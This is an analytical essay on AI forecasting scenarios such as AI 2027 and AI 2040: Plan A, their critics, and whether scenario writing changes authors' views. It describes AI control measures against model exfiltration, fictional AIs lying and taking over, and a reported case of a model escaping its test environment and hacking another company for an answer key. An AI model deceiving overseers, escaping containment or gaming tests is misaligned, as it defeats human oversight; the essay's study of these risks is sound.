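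Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote about whole futures using what he called nearcasting, which asks what would happen if transformative AI arrived soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. In *Success without dignity* (2023), people avoid an AI takeover even though the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Developers apply fairly basic precautions to models of roughly human ability, such as having AI systems check one another. These turn out to be good enough, and the models then help make their successors safe. The subtitle calls it a story of "avoiding catastrophe by luck".

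The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* adds dates and actors. After the committee's vote, OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from one another, catches them lying and shuts them down. It goes back to an older model and trains successors whose reasoning people can read. The government gives OpenBrain much of its American rivals' computing power, which makes the delay possible. In 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence. Zvi likens this ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw, and complains that *AI 2027* offered no practical path forward. The ending does show that such a path would need more time for alignment, since OpenBrain solves in a few months a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

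### How *AI 2040* reaches superintelligence

*AI 2040: Plan A* allows about ten years for the same problem. It is the most detailed success story for AI published so far. The PDF is 90 pages long, according to TIMEWELL, and more than a dozen supplements cover subjects from covert projects to the ownership of distant galaxies. The six authors also sketch four alternatives: sabotaging China's projects (Plan B), spending part of the American lead on safety (Plan C), racing (Plan D) and shutting AI development down (Plan S).

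The table gives the main steps of Plan A and what each one needs.

| Period | What happens | What the story needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | The United States pays for inspection equipment, and AI dominates the presidential election | Luck: the winner wants a deal |
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal, and companies stop training new models for about six months | China prefers an enforced tie to a race, and inspectors find nearly all the chips |
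| Early 2030s | Companies resume training in monitored data centres and publish their research. Both countries raise a shared limit on ability in step | Regulators recognise dangerous models |
| Mid-2030s | Progress stops at AI as able as the best human experts, and vast numbers of copies work on alignment | The copies can't escape. Unsolved: people can tell whether their research is sound |
| 2040 | AI systems take over final control of matters such as nuclear launches, people keep control of ordinary policy, and superintelligence follows | Unsolved: alignment works, and governments can be sure of it |

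Philosophers have sorted stories of human survival into four kinds. Powerful AI may prove impossible to build, people may ban it, it may have no goal that leads it to destroy humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable any system that has such a goal. *AI 2040* relies on a temporary ban, then on detection, then on safe goals. The plan doesn't depend on the expert-level AIs of the 2030s being trustworthy. According to Astral Codex Ten, guards search everyone who leaves the data centres, AIs from rival companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and the network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue, an option OpenBrain didn't have in the slowdown ending. However, a longer pause helps only if the deal lasts as long.

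The authors also played out the plan in about ten tabletop exercises that began with both governments interested in a deal. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that these went much better on average than the project's usual games. About two failed in the same way. Governments restricted computing power but did not require companies to publish their research, so alignment made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. In another game alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. About ten games run by the plan's own authors can't show how likely these outcomes are, but they suggest that the plan depends on the publishing requirement. Kokotajlo thinks this requirement is probably also the part that governments are least likely to adopt.

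### The estimates that carry the plan

The plan depends most on two numbers. Inspectors have to find about 98.5 percent of the chips, and a secret project using the rest has to take more than a decade to overtake everyone else. The plan's supplement on covert projects gives an 80 percent range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could divert undetected if it began a year before the deal. This estimate assumes that the United States enforces the rules competently.

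The estimate of a decade is shakier. One reader noticed that the deal stops the race about a year short of superintelligence, and asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work. The answer depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research down. As a rough model, suppose the speed of research is proportional to computing power raised to the power *a*. Work that would take all the world's chips one year would then take 1.5 percent of them

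(1 / 0.015)ᵃ years.

If *a* is 1, so that half the chips means half the speed, the secret project would take 67 years. If *a* is 0.5 it would take about 8, and if *a* is 0.3 about 3.5. The true figures would be lower, because the project could read everything the other companies publish. The plan is meant to limit this by having most progress after the deal come from more chips rather than better algorithms, since spies can copy algorithms but not chips.

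Kokotajlo argues that if a few hidden chips could produce a superintelligence in two years, the leading companies' giant data centres could do it in months, so people who expect secret projects to be fast should consider the present race even more dangerous than they do now. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make the deal last any longer, and a plan that allows ten years for alignment is in trouble if the deal lasts only four.

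The authors don't expect the world to adopt the plan. TIMEWELL gives their estimate of the chance of adoption as 3 to 15 percent, while the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo gives 5 to 20 percent for the plan "or something like it". The looser wording may explain the difference, or the estimate may have changed, since Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo had already revised his. He puts the chance of total catastrophe after adoption at 15 percent, so the higher range implies a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. He compares the remaining danger to Russian roulette, but recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

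Greenblatt, one of his co-authors, had made a similar comparison earlier, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under his own Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. He still concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on staff inside the AI companies. The best plan is therefore not always the best one for a particular person to work on.

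### Objections to the details

The most technical criticism concerns the chips that accumulate while the deal is in force. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares them to dry wood that a spark could ignite. Kokotajlo accepts the danger. Companies that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might, with the extra chips of 2033, be a month away if the deal collapsed. Davidson adds that how much worse this makes things depends on how dangerous the race was to begin with. If it would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster race is hardly worse. But for someone who puts the original risk at 10 percent and expects a shortage of chips to prevent any sudden leap, the plan could create the explosion it is supposed to prevent.

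The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Each country would also build its new data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the other side could seize them without firing missiles at cities. If the deal broke down, each government could destroy the other's new chips.

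Rodriguez asked whether a government would do this when it would wreck its own economy too. Kokotajlo admitted he worries that it might not. He imagined a new American president who trusts some promising alignment research and lets companies race ahead, while other governments are too uncertain to retaliate. He thought even this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several extra years to prepare.

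Davidson would rather restrict new chips and let algorithms improve. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative, but said that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that safer methods may need ten times as much computing power. Letting algorithms improve would also help a secret project, which can copy them. A plan that says only "The two countries should slow AI down" leaves out this choice between risking a faster race if the deal collapses and risking a stronger secret project while it holds.

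Another critic asked whether *AI 2040* describes a deal at all. The scenario explains how each country can see what the other is doing and how each can cripple the other's economy, but it gives no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. When governments disagree over whether a training method is safe, they argue and threaten until the side with more bargaining power wins. Real agreements usually limit this, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. The critic also doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but governments would learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who might disagree.

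One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, that anyone with a better design should propose it, and that even the loose version would improve on the status quo. This answers the charge that the deal would work badly, but not the critic's other worry, that neither president would sign an agreement exposing so much of the economy without knowing how disputes would end.

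The same critic was unsure that China would see itself as losing. The American lead in AI models was perhaps eight months, and China was ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. The author conceded that if China caught up, or didn't see the danger in being a few months behind, the argument that it would want a deal would be much weaker, though the United States would then have more reason to want one. Zvi quotes a related objection from the commentator Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality but not permanent inferiority. In the scenario, the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout. Friedman argues that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment".

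A more precise objection concerned privacy. The plan caps the computing power for AI services that keep no records of what users type at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 100 billion for services without that protection. If people did nearly everything through AI, governments could read almost all of it. The author answered that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and even without its ban on new freely downloadable models. By this account, these rules are not essential, and a government that liked the rest of the plan could drop them.

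One reader answered the success story with a short failure story. An Indian company publishes a training method that makes its AI smoother to use, and the Indian regulator approves it. Academics feel that the model has also become cleverer, though standard tests don't detect this. They write to the American government's AI institute, which is also dealing with complaints about a biased European model, a Brazilian model that is too persuasive, and an ocean data centre that is harming fish. The trouble comes from what Clausewitz called friction, the buildup of small difficulties, without a conspiracy or even a clear breach of the rules. The story makes it easier to believe Kokotajlo's own prediction that if the plan fails, it will probably be because regulators approve a dangerous system, most likely early on, while they are still learning.

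Nate Soares called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but he criticized its account of the mid-2030s. He expects people who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press on. He doubts that the plan would work as written, but he thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down, so trying it "doesn't look completely fatal" to him.

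### Objections to the premise

Other critics raised objections that they could have made after reading only the headline. Many of them don't expect superintelligence soon, so they think the plan imposes huge costs to prevent something that isn't going to happen. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned about making Mythos safe if companies had paused in 2023. Thomas Larsen replied that under the plan, companies would advance quickly to expert-level AI and pause only then. Tabarrok pointed out that the plan's first recommendation is still to buy time. His question is a good one to ask about pauses in general, but *AI 2040* answers it by having the expert-level AIs do most of the research.

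Ramez Naam went through the proposed restrictions one by one and concluded that the plan would lead to authoritarianism, even if nobody intended it. He wanted AI safety to preserve privacy, competition and a balance of power. Zvi replied that everyone wants these things, and that Naam had not explained how to keep them once machines became more capable than people. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the two sides disagreed because they were picturing different technologies. He suggested that they agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Zvi liked the idea but doubted that anybody would keep to the agreement.

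James Pethokoukis, who writes in favour of faster economic growth, doubted the scenario's economics even if its assumptions about technology are granted. In *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he wondered how much that weakness affected the policies. The scenario has the American economy growing by about 85 percent in 2032–33. Most of the plan would survive much slower growth, since inspectors could still count chips. But the authors prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown partly because they think people will tolerate a long agreement only if it keeps making them richer. That reason would be weaker if the boom never came.

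### Optimists who write plans, and optimists who refuse

The AI Futures Project complains that hardly anyone tests their own proposals by writing a scenario, and asks critics to compare *AI 2040* with the best existing plan, "if they can find any". Astral Codex Ten describes the scenario as a floor for other plans. When a politician proposes something else, voters can ask where it leads and whether that outcome is as good as the one in *AI 2040*.

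Some optimists have written at length about how AI could go well. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He goes through the diseases it might cure and the economies it might lift out of poverty. But he set out to describe the world after things have gone right, so he says much less about how developers would keep the AI under control. At least one reader of *AI 2027* wrote an optimistic rival timeline, but another reader complained that it ended too soon. The five futures from the Centre for Future Generations are also detailed, but none of them is a plan.

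According to Zvi, Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, rejects the demand for a plan and thinks muddling through is the better strategy. There is a serious case for this, since Rodriguez observed that countries built up arms control piecemeal over about forty years, mostly in response to particular crises, and a plan written in 2026 can't anticipate what people will learn by 2032. Kokotajlo agrees that any success will involve a lot of improvisation, but he replies that armies that haven't planned lose, even though no war goes according to plan.

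The demand is unfair to people who don't expect superintelligence, because they have no reason to explain how the world would survive it. It would be fair to ask them for a dated forecast of the slower progress they do expect. People who expect superintelligence and favour muddling through do have a reason to explain how the world would survive. They can't list every crisis in advance, but they can write out one: what goes wrong, who notices, which law lets them act, and how many months they have before the next model is ready.

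## How often scenario writing has changed its authors' views

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a lot of plans fail when somebody games them out, or at least turn out to have problems their authors hadn't noticed. He gave no figures for how often this happens, and nobody else seems to have published any. If writing scenarios often changed their authors' minds, people who favour muddling through would have more reason to write a scenario of it.

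The table gives a rough count based on what scenario writers have said in interviews and blog posts. A change of view counts if someone who worked on a scenario has described it publicly and linked it, at least loosely, to that work. Corrections that readers supplied after publication don't count, because they are evidence about the effects of criticism rather than of writing.

| What changed | Cases | What they were |
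|---|---|---|
| The writer noticed something new | 6 | What chatbots would say about their feelings; why trailing companies would call for regulation; lie detectors; not knowing what goals an AI would have; the lack of a believable long slowdown; Scott Alexander's list of ten topics |
| The writer revised a plan | 2 | Inspection equipment before a treaty; American regulation before a deal with China |
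| A numerical forecast moved | 3 | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AGI while they worked on *AI 2027*; Kokotajlo's date for automated coding, by one month, in 2026 |
| An overall conclusion reversed | 0 | None |

All eleven cases come from Kokotajlo and people who worked with him. Someone else might count Alexander's list alone as ten cases, but the last row would still be zero.

### Things the writers had not considered

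Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has a section on "chatbot class consciousness", which grew out of the question of what chatbots would say about their feelings. This gave him a new question and a guess at the answer, but he doesn't say that it overturned anything he had believed.

Kokotajlo's point that trailing companies would call for regulation goes further, because it contradicts a common expectation. Outsiders can't read the scenario he wrote at OpenAI, and no company has yet pulled ahead in the way it describes, so it is hard to tell whether he was right. In the summer of 2026, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Neither was trailing, but companies can support regulation for other reasons.

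In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo for something he had learned from writing *AI 2027*. He gave the regulation example, which came from the older, unpublished scenario, and then the lie detectors, which a player had suggested in a game. Neither came from writing *AI 2027*, but he was speaking off the cuff and his team alternated between writing and playing, so this counts only slightly against the method.

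Lifland has since given two examples that did come from writing the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalls that the team had to decide what its misaligned AI wanted and realized they didn't know. They listed hypotheses, which someone arguing only that an AI would be "misaligned" never has to do. The list grew into one of the scenario's supplements, and the team used the most likely hypothesis in the story, where the AI comes to want for their own sake the things that help with almost any goal. Lifland thinks they gave this a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

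Lifland's other example is the hopeful ending, which in the published version needs a slowdown of only a few months to solve alignment. The team tried for some time to write an ending that would still work if alignment took much longer, but every version needed geopolitical assumptions that were too hard to believe. This is the best of the six cases because the team wanted to succeed, and the project's own standard treats failing to write a believable success as the informative result. *AI 2040* later focused mostly on the geopolitics, though Lifland doesn't say that this failure was the reason.

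### What Scott Alexander updated on

Alexander came to *AI 2027* late and mostly rewrote other people's drafts. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists ten topics on which he changed his mind to some degree. Among them:

- Hacking will frighten governments before AI-assisted bioterrorism does, because AI is improving quickly at coding and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.
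- A country that is about to lose the race may do something desperate first, such as attacking data centres.
- Better algorithms could take AI to superintelligence in about a year even if the supply of chips stood still.
- Freely downloadable models will matter little, because they are a year or two behind and the whole takeoff may last no longer than that.
- Safety may depend on whether AI systems reason in English, which people can read, or in a faster internal code.
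- If events move this fast, there will be no time for legislation, and the outcome will depend on a few people inside the companies.

Alexander remained doubtful about another item on the list, the very fast automation of the physical economy. The historical comparison is Willow Run, the factory that Ford built for the US government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was producing a bomber every hour. *AI 2027* supposes that a superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year. Alexander acknowledged that the other forecasters had done their homework and that he had only "vague heuristics" to set against their work.

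So "updated" can mean moving from thinking a claim absurd to thinking it unlikely. Alexander gave no probabilities for any of the ten topics, before or after. On automation, he changed his view out of respect for his colleagues' research, which he could have read without the story. Most of his updates also make the events of *AI 2027* easier to believe. Koehler's account of explanation predicts this of anyone who spends months writing a persuasive story, whether or not the story is true.

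At least one of Alexander's changes of view affected his advice. He came to think that a great deal would depend on insiders at AI companies, so he opposed campaigns urging safety-minded employees to leave and was tempted to encourage more safety-minded people to join. He warned readers that he had not checked this advice with experts.

### A workshop and its survey

Lifland and others tried the method on a larger group. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes three sessions:

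1. Each participant wrote a five-stage scenario running from the present to superintelligence.
2. In groups of three, participants read, discussed and revised one another's scenarios. They considered questions such as when they would expect superintelligence if they saw another person's story come true up to a certain stage. Similar questions covered the chance that humanity would lose control and the chance of a good future.
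3. The groups carried on discussing and revising as they liked, and then gave feedback.

Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey said the workshop had been a good use of their time. Respondents generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was useful mostly because it made people do something they had already wanted to do.

Participants preferred the writing, although the AI Futures Project relies on outside readers to find the steps a writer has missed. But participants were reporting what felt valuable, and feeling that you have learned something is weak evidence that your view has changed. In the experiments on explaining mechanisms, people reliably felt that they understood less afterwards, yet their opinions mostly stayed the same.

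The questions in the second session come close to measuring changed views, but they ask how far a forecast would move if certain events happened. Seeing events happen should change anyone's forecast more than writing them down. Lifland's account includes no answers to these questions and no forecasts from before and after the writing. When Romeo Dean and another organiser ran a version for a student AI safety group, they dropped the probability questions, the part a researcher would most want to keep, and thought the session was better for it.

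### Two revised plans and no reversals

The AI Futures Project added a crash programme for inspection equipment to its plan and said that writing the plan had changed its policy priorities. Of the two revised plans, this is the clearer example of a change in views.

Another possible example concerns the order of events in *AI 2040*. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it, because China's progress depends largely on American progress and would slow with it. He reached this view around the time the scenario came out. The finished story, critics or the politics of 2026 may have led him to it, but he hasn't said which.

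None of these authors reports switching between expecting catastrophe and expecting things to go well while writing a scenario, or giving up a treaty they had set out to recommend. If plans prove unworkable as often as Kokotajlo says, it is surprising that no author has published an example of their own.

The count of zero may reflect which scenarios get published more than how writing them affects people's views. A writer who discovers halfway through that a plan can't work may abandon the scenario along with the plan. People can also lose one reason for a conclusion and still hold it for others, as Max Harms remained pessimistic despite his objections to *AI 2027*.

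### How the forecasts moved

Forecasts are easier to study than plans because these authors have published their forecasts for years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI was 50% likely to arrive.

In January 2024, when work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By February 2025 he had moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much would remain to be done after AI had mastered a set of benchmarks.

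Lifland's forecast moved much further, from 2038 in January 2024 to 2031 at publication in April 2025. The change came partly from early versions of the timelines model and partly from unexpectedly high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. He has forgotten exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Over those 15 months the gap between the two men shrank from eleven years to three. They may have shared evidence, or Lifland may have absorbed his colleagues' opinions, and he can't fully separate these explanations.

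The scenario's takeoff stayed in 2027 even though the forecasts changed. Lifland told AXRP that the team could easily change the figures for computing power in a finished draft, but that moving the takeoff by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. A long scenario can therefore lag behind its authors' views.

After publication, their median forecasts moved later and then back earlier. The table uses AGI for 2025 and a lower milestone, the Automated Coder, for 2026. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

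| Period | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | AGI: 2028 to December 2030 | AGI: 2031 to January 2035 | Corrections to the old model, slower progress than in the story, a new model |
| January to April 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 | Automated Coder: early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks, impressive new AI models |
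| April to August 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 to November 2027 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 to January 2030 | New ways to estimate the date, from programmers' speed and company revenue |

Outside criticism contributed to the forecast changes of 2025. Peter Johnson, a reader, and later Titotal found problems in the timelines model. After correcting it and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, Lifland moved his median to 2033 in July. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and then to 2030 as events progressed more slowly than in the scenario. In December the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

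Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed much of this. The nonprofit METR had published new measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one.

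In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

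5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. In the full model the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work. The authors also settled that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which they had left unclear before. A little of the movement since April may therefore come from a change in the question.

The finished scenario affected these dates mainly by giving the authors something to compare real events with. Kokotajlo compared the world with *AI 2027*, found it moving at about 75 percent of the story's speed, and set his forecast one month earlier than the model's. That one-month shift is the only change the authors attribute specifically to the scenario. The rest came from benchmarks, new AI models, corrections, conversations and better modelling. Neither man says he changed a date because he tried to write a step and found it implausible.

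Kokotajlo's earlier record supports the same conclusion. The two largest recorded shifts in his median, from about 2070 to 2050 and then to 2030, both happened by the end of 2020, before the workshop that produced *What 2026 looks like*. His median was 2029 when he published that scenario, and it fell to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI.

Still, the modelling that changed both men's forecasts in 2024 and 2025 was part of the *AI 2027* project, and they might not have done it without a scenario to support. If so, writing the scenario changed their forecasts indirectly, by giving them a reason to do research, and a grant to build a timelines model might have had the same effect.

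### Accuracy is a separate question

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after its publication in April 2025, would instead come about 32 months after publication (21 / 0.65), around December 2027.

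Some predictions were too high and others too low. The authors had expected AI to score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Most qualitative predictions were on pace.

In July the project revised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August to a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate than earlier ones. China had apparently not merged its AI companies' research. The authors' biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey they used. They suspect they chose the wrong survey, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year ago. One commenter replied that he trusted the survey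 more than their impressions, since they mostly meet people who care about AI. The authors set the questions and graded the answers themselves, so outside graders would be an improvement.

Even a perfect grade would not show that writing the scenario had taught its authors anything, because they could have written down what they already believed. Kokotajlo explains the accuracy of *What 2026 looks like* in roughly this way. He had followed the field for years, and he thinks dozens of other people could have written something as accurate if they had not been busy with their jobs. The grade also doesn't measure what the authors believed at publication, since Kokotajlo had already moved his median to 2028 but left the story set in 2027.

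A writer who changes their mind can also become less accurate, as the foxes did in Tetlock's scenario exercise. Alexander's item about hacking has held up well so far. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Crediting the scenario for Alexander's accuracy would require knowing what he expected before he worked on it.

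### Growing confidence and common ground

Writing a scenario is supposed to make people humbler, and Kokotajlo said in 2021 that it did. By August 2026 he and his co-authors felt "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts. He explained that three methods of estimating the date had given him nearly the same answer, and that tracking the world against *AI 2027* gave a similar one. The methods use different data, but Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them and already had a date in mind. The authors acknowledge in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

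Brendan Halstead, their co-author, moved the other way. His version of the model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he lowered it to 60 percent because 70 felt too confident. Lifland's range was wider still, with a 10 percent chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after October 2070. He and Kokotajlo remained about two years apart on the median. When a reader asked why they were not converging, Lifland called the situation "somewhat concerning".

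The most public attempt to test the authors' views against their opponents' used discussion rather than a new scenario. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and the other authors on both sides revised it until they all accepted it.

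Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides thought AI would probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, but might still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that alignment was unsolved and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They also thought AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors agreed to this "only barely".

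Both sides learned that they disagreed less than they had assumed, which changed their view of each other but apparently not of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan still expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* authors expected AI to transform the world within ten. The agreement about 2029 may not have lasted. A reader of the August 2026 update pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was by then less than two and a half years away, or around the beginning of 2029 at the latest.

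### A study that would settle it

Nobody has counted the scenarios that left their authors' views unchanged, so the eleven cases of changed views don't show how often the method has this effect. Eleven would be impressive out of 15 scenarios but not out of 500. The 15 or so entries in the AI Futures Project's contest and the six scenarios that participants shared from Lifland's workshop might include some that changed nothing, but no one has reported asking the writers. The people who have described their experience also promote the method, so they have more reason to remember its successes than the times it had no effect.

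An experiment could supply the missing comparison:

1. Researchers recruit people who already support a particular AI policy. Each person describes the policy in a page, gives probabilities for ten statements, some of which will prove true or false within a year, and states an overall conclusion.
2. Everyone receives the same file of recent data.
3. The researchers randomly assign half of them to spend four hours writing a stepwise scenario in which the policy is tried. The others spend four hours on an ordinary essay about the same policy.
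4. All of them answer the original questions again that evening and a month later, and revise their page if they want to.
5. Judges who don't know who wrote what compare the old and new pages, and decide whether a load-bearing step has changed.

The study needs the essay group because four hours of thought in any form might change somebody's mind. A third group that only read the data would show how much of the change in views came from new information. The researchers would also have to follow up with everyone who dropped out partway, since people whose plans are failing may be the most likely to quit.

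If 10 percent of the essay writers and 20 percent of the scenario writers revised a step their conclusion depended on, a study would need about 200 people in each of those two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Reversals are presumably rarer, so detecting a difference in them would take more people.

Scoring the forecasts made before and after writing a scenario would show whether the changes made them more accurate. A common penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Moving from 60 to 80 percent lowers the penalty from 0.16 to 0.04 if the event happens, and raises it from 0.36 to 0.64 if it doesn't.

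Four hours of writing can't substitute for the year that went into *AI 2040*. In a project of that size, the authors could record their forecasts and recommendations before they begin, then note the date and cause of every change, such as a step they couldn't write, a game, a reader's comment, or a new benchmark score. Workshops could start doing this sooner and with less effort. Participants in Lifland's were already asked how their forecasts would change, so organisers would only need to collect the forecasts themselves before and after the writing and publish both sets.
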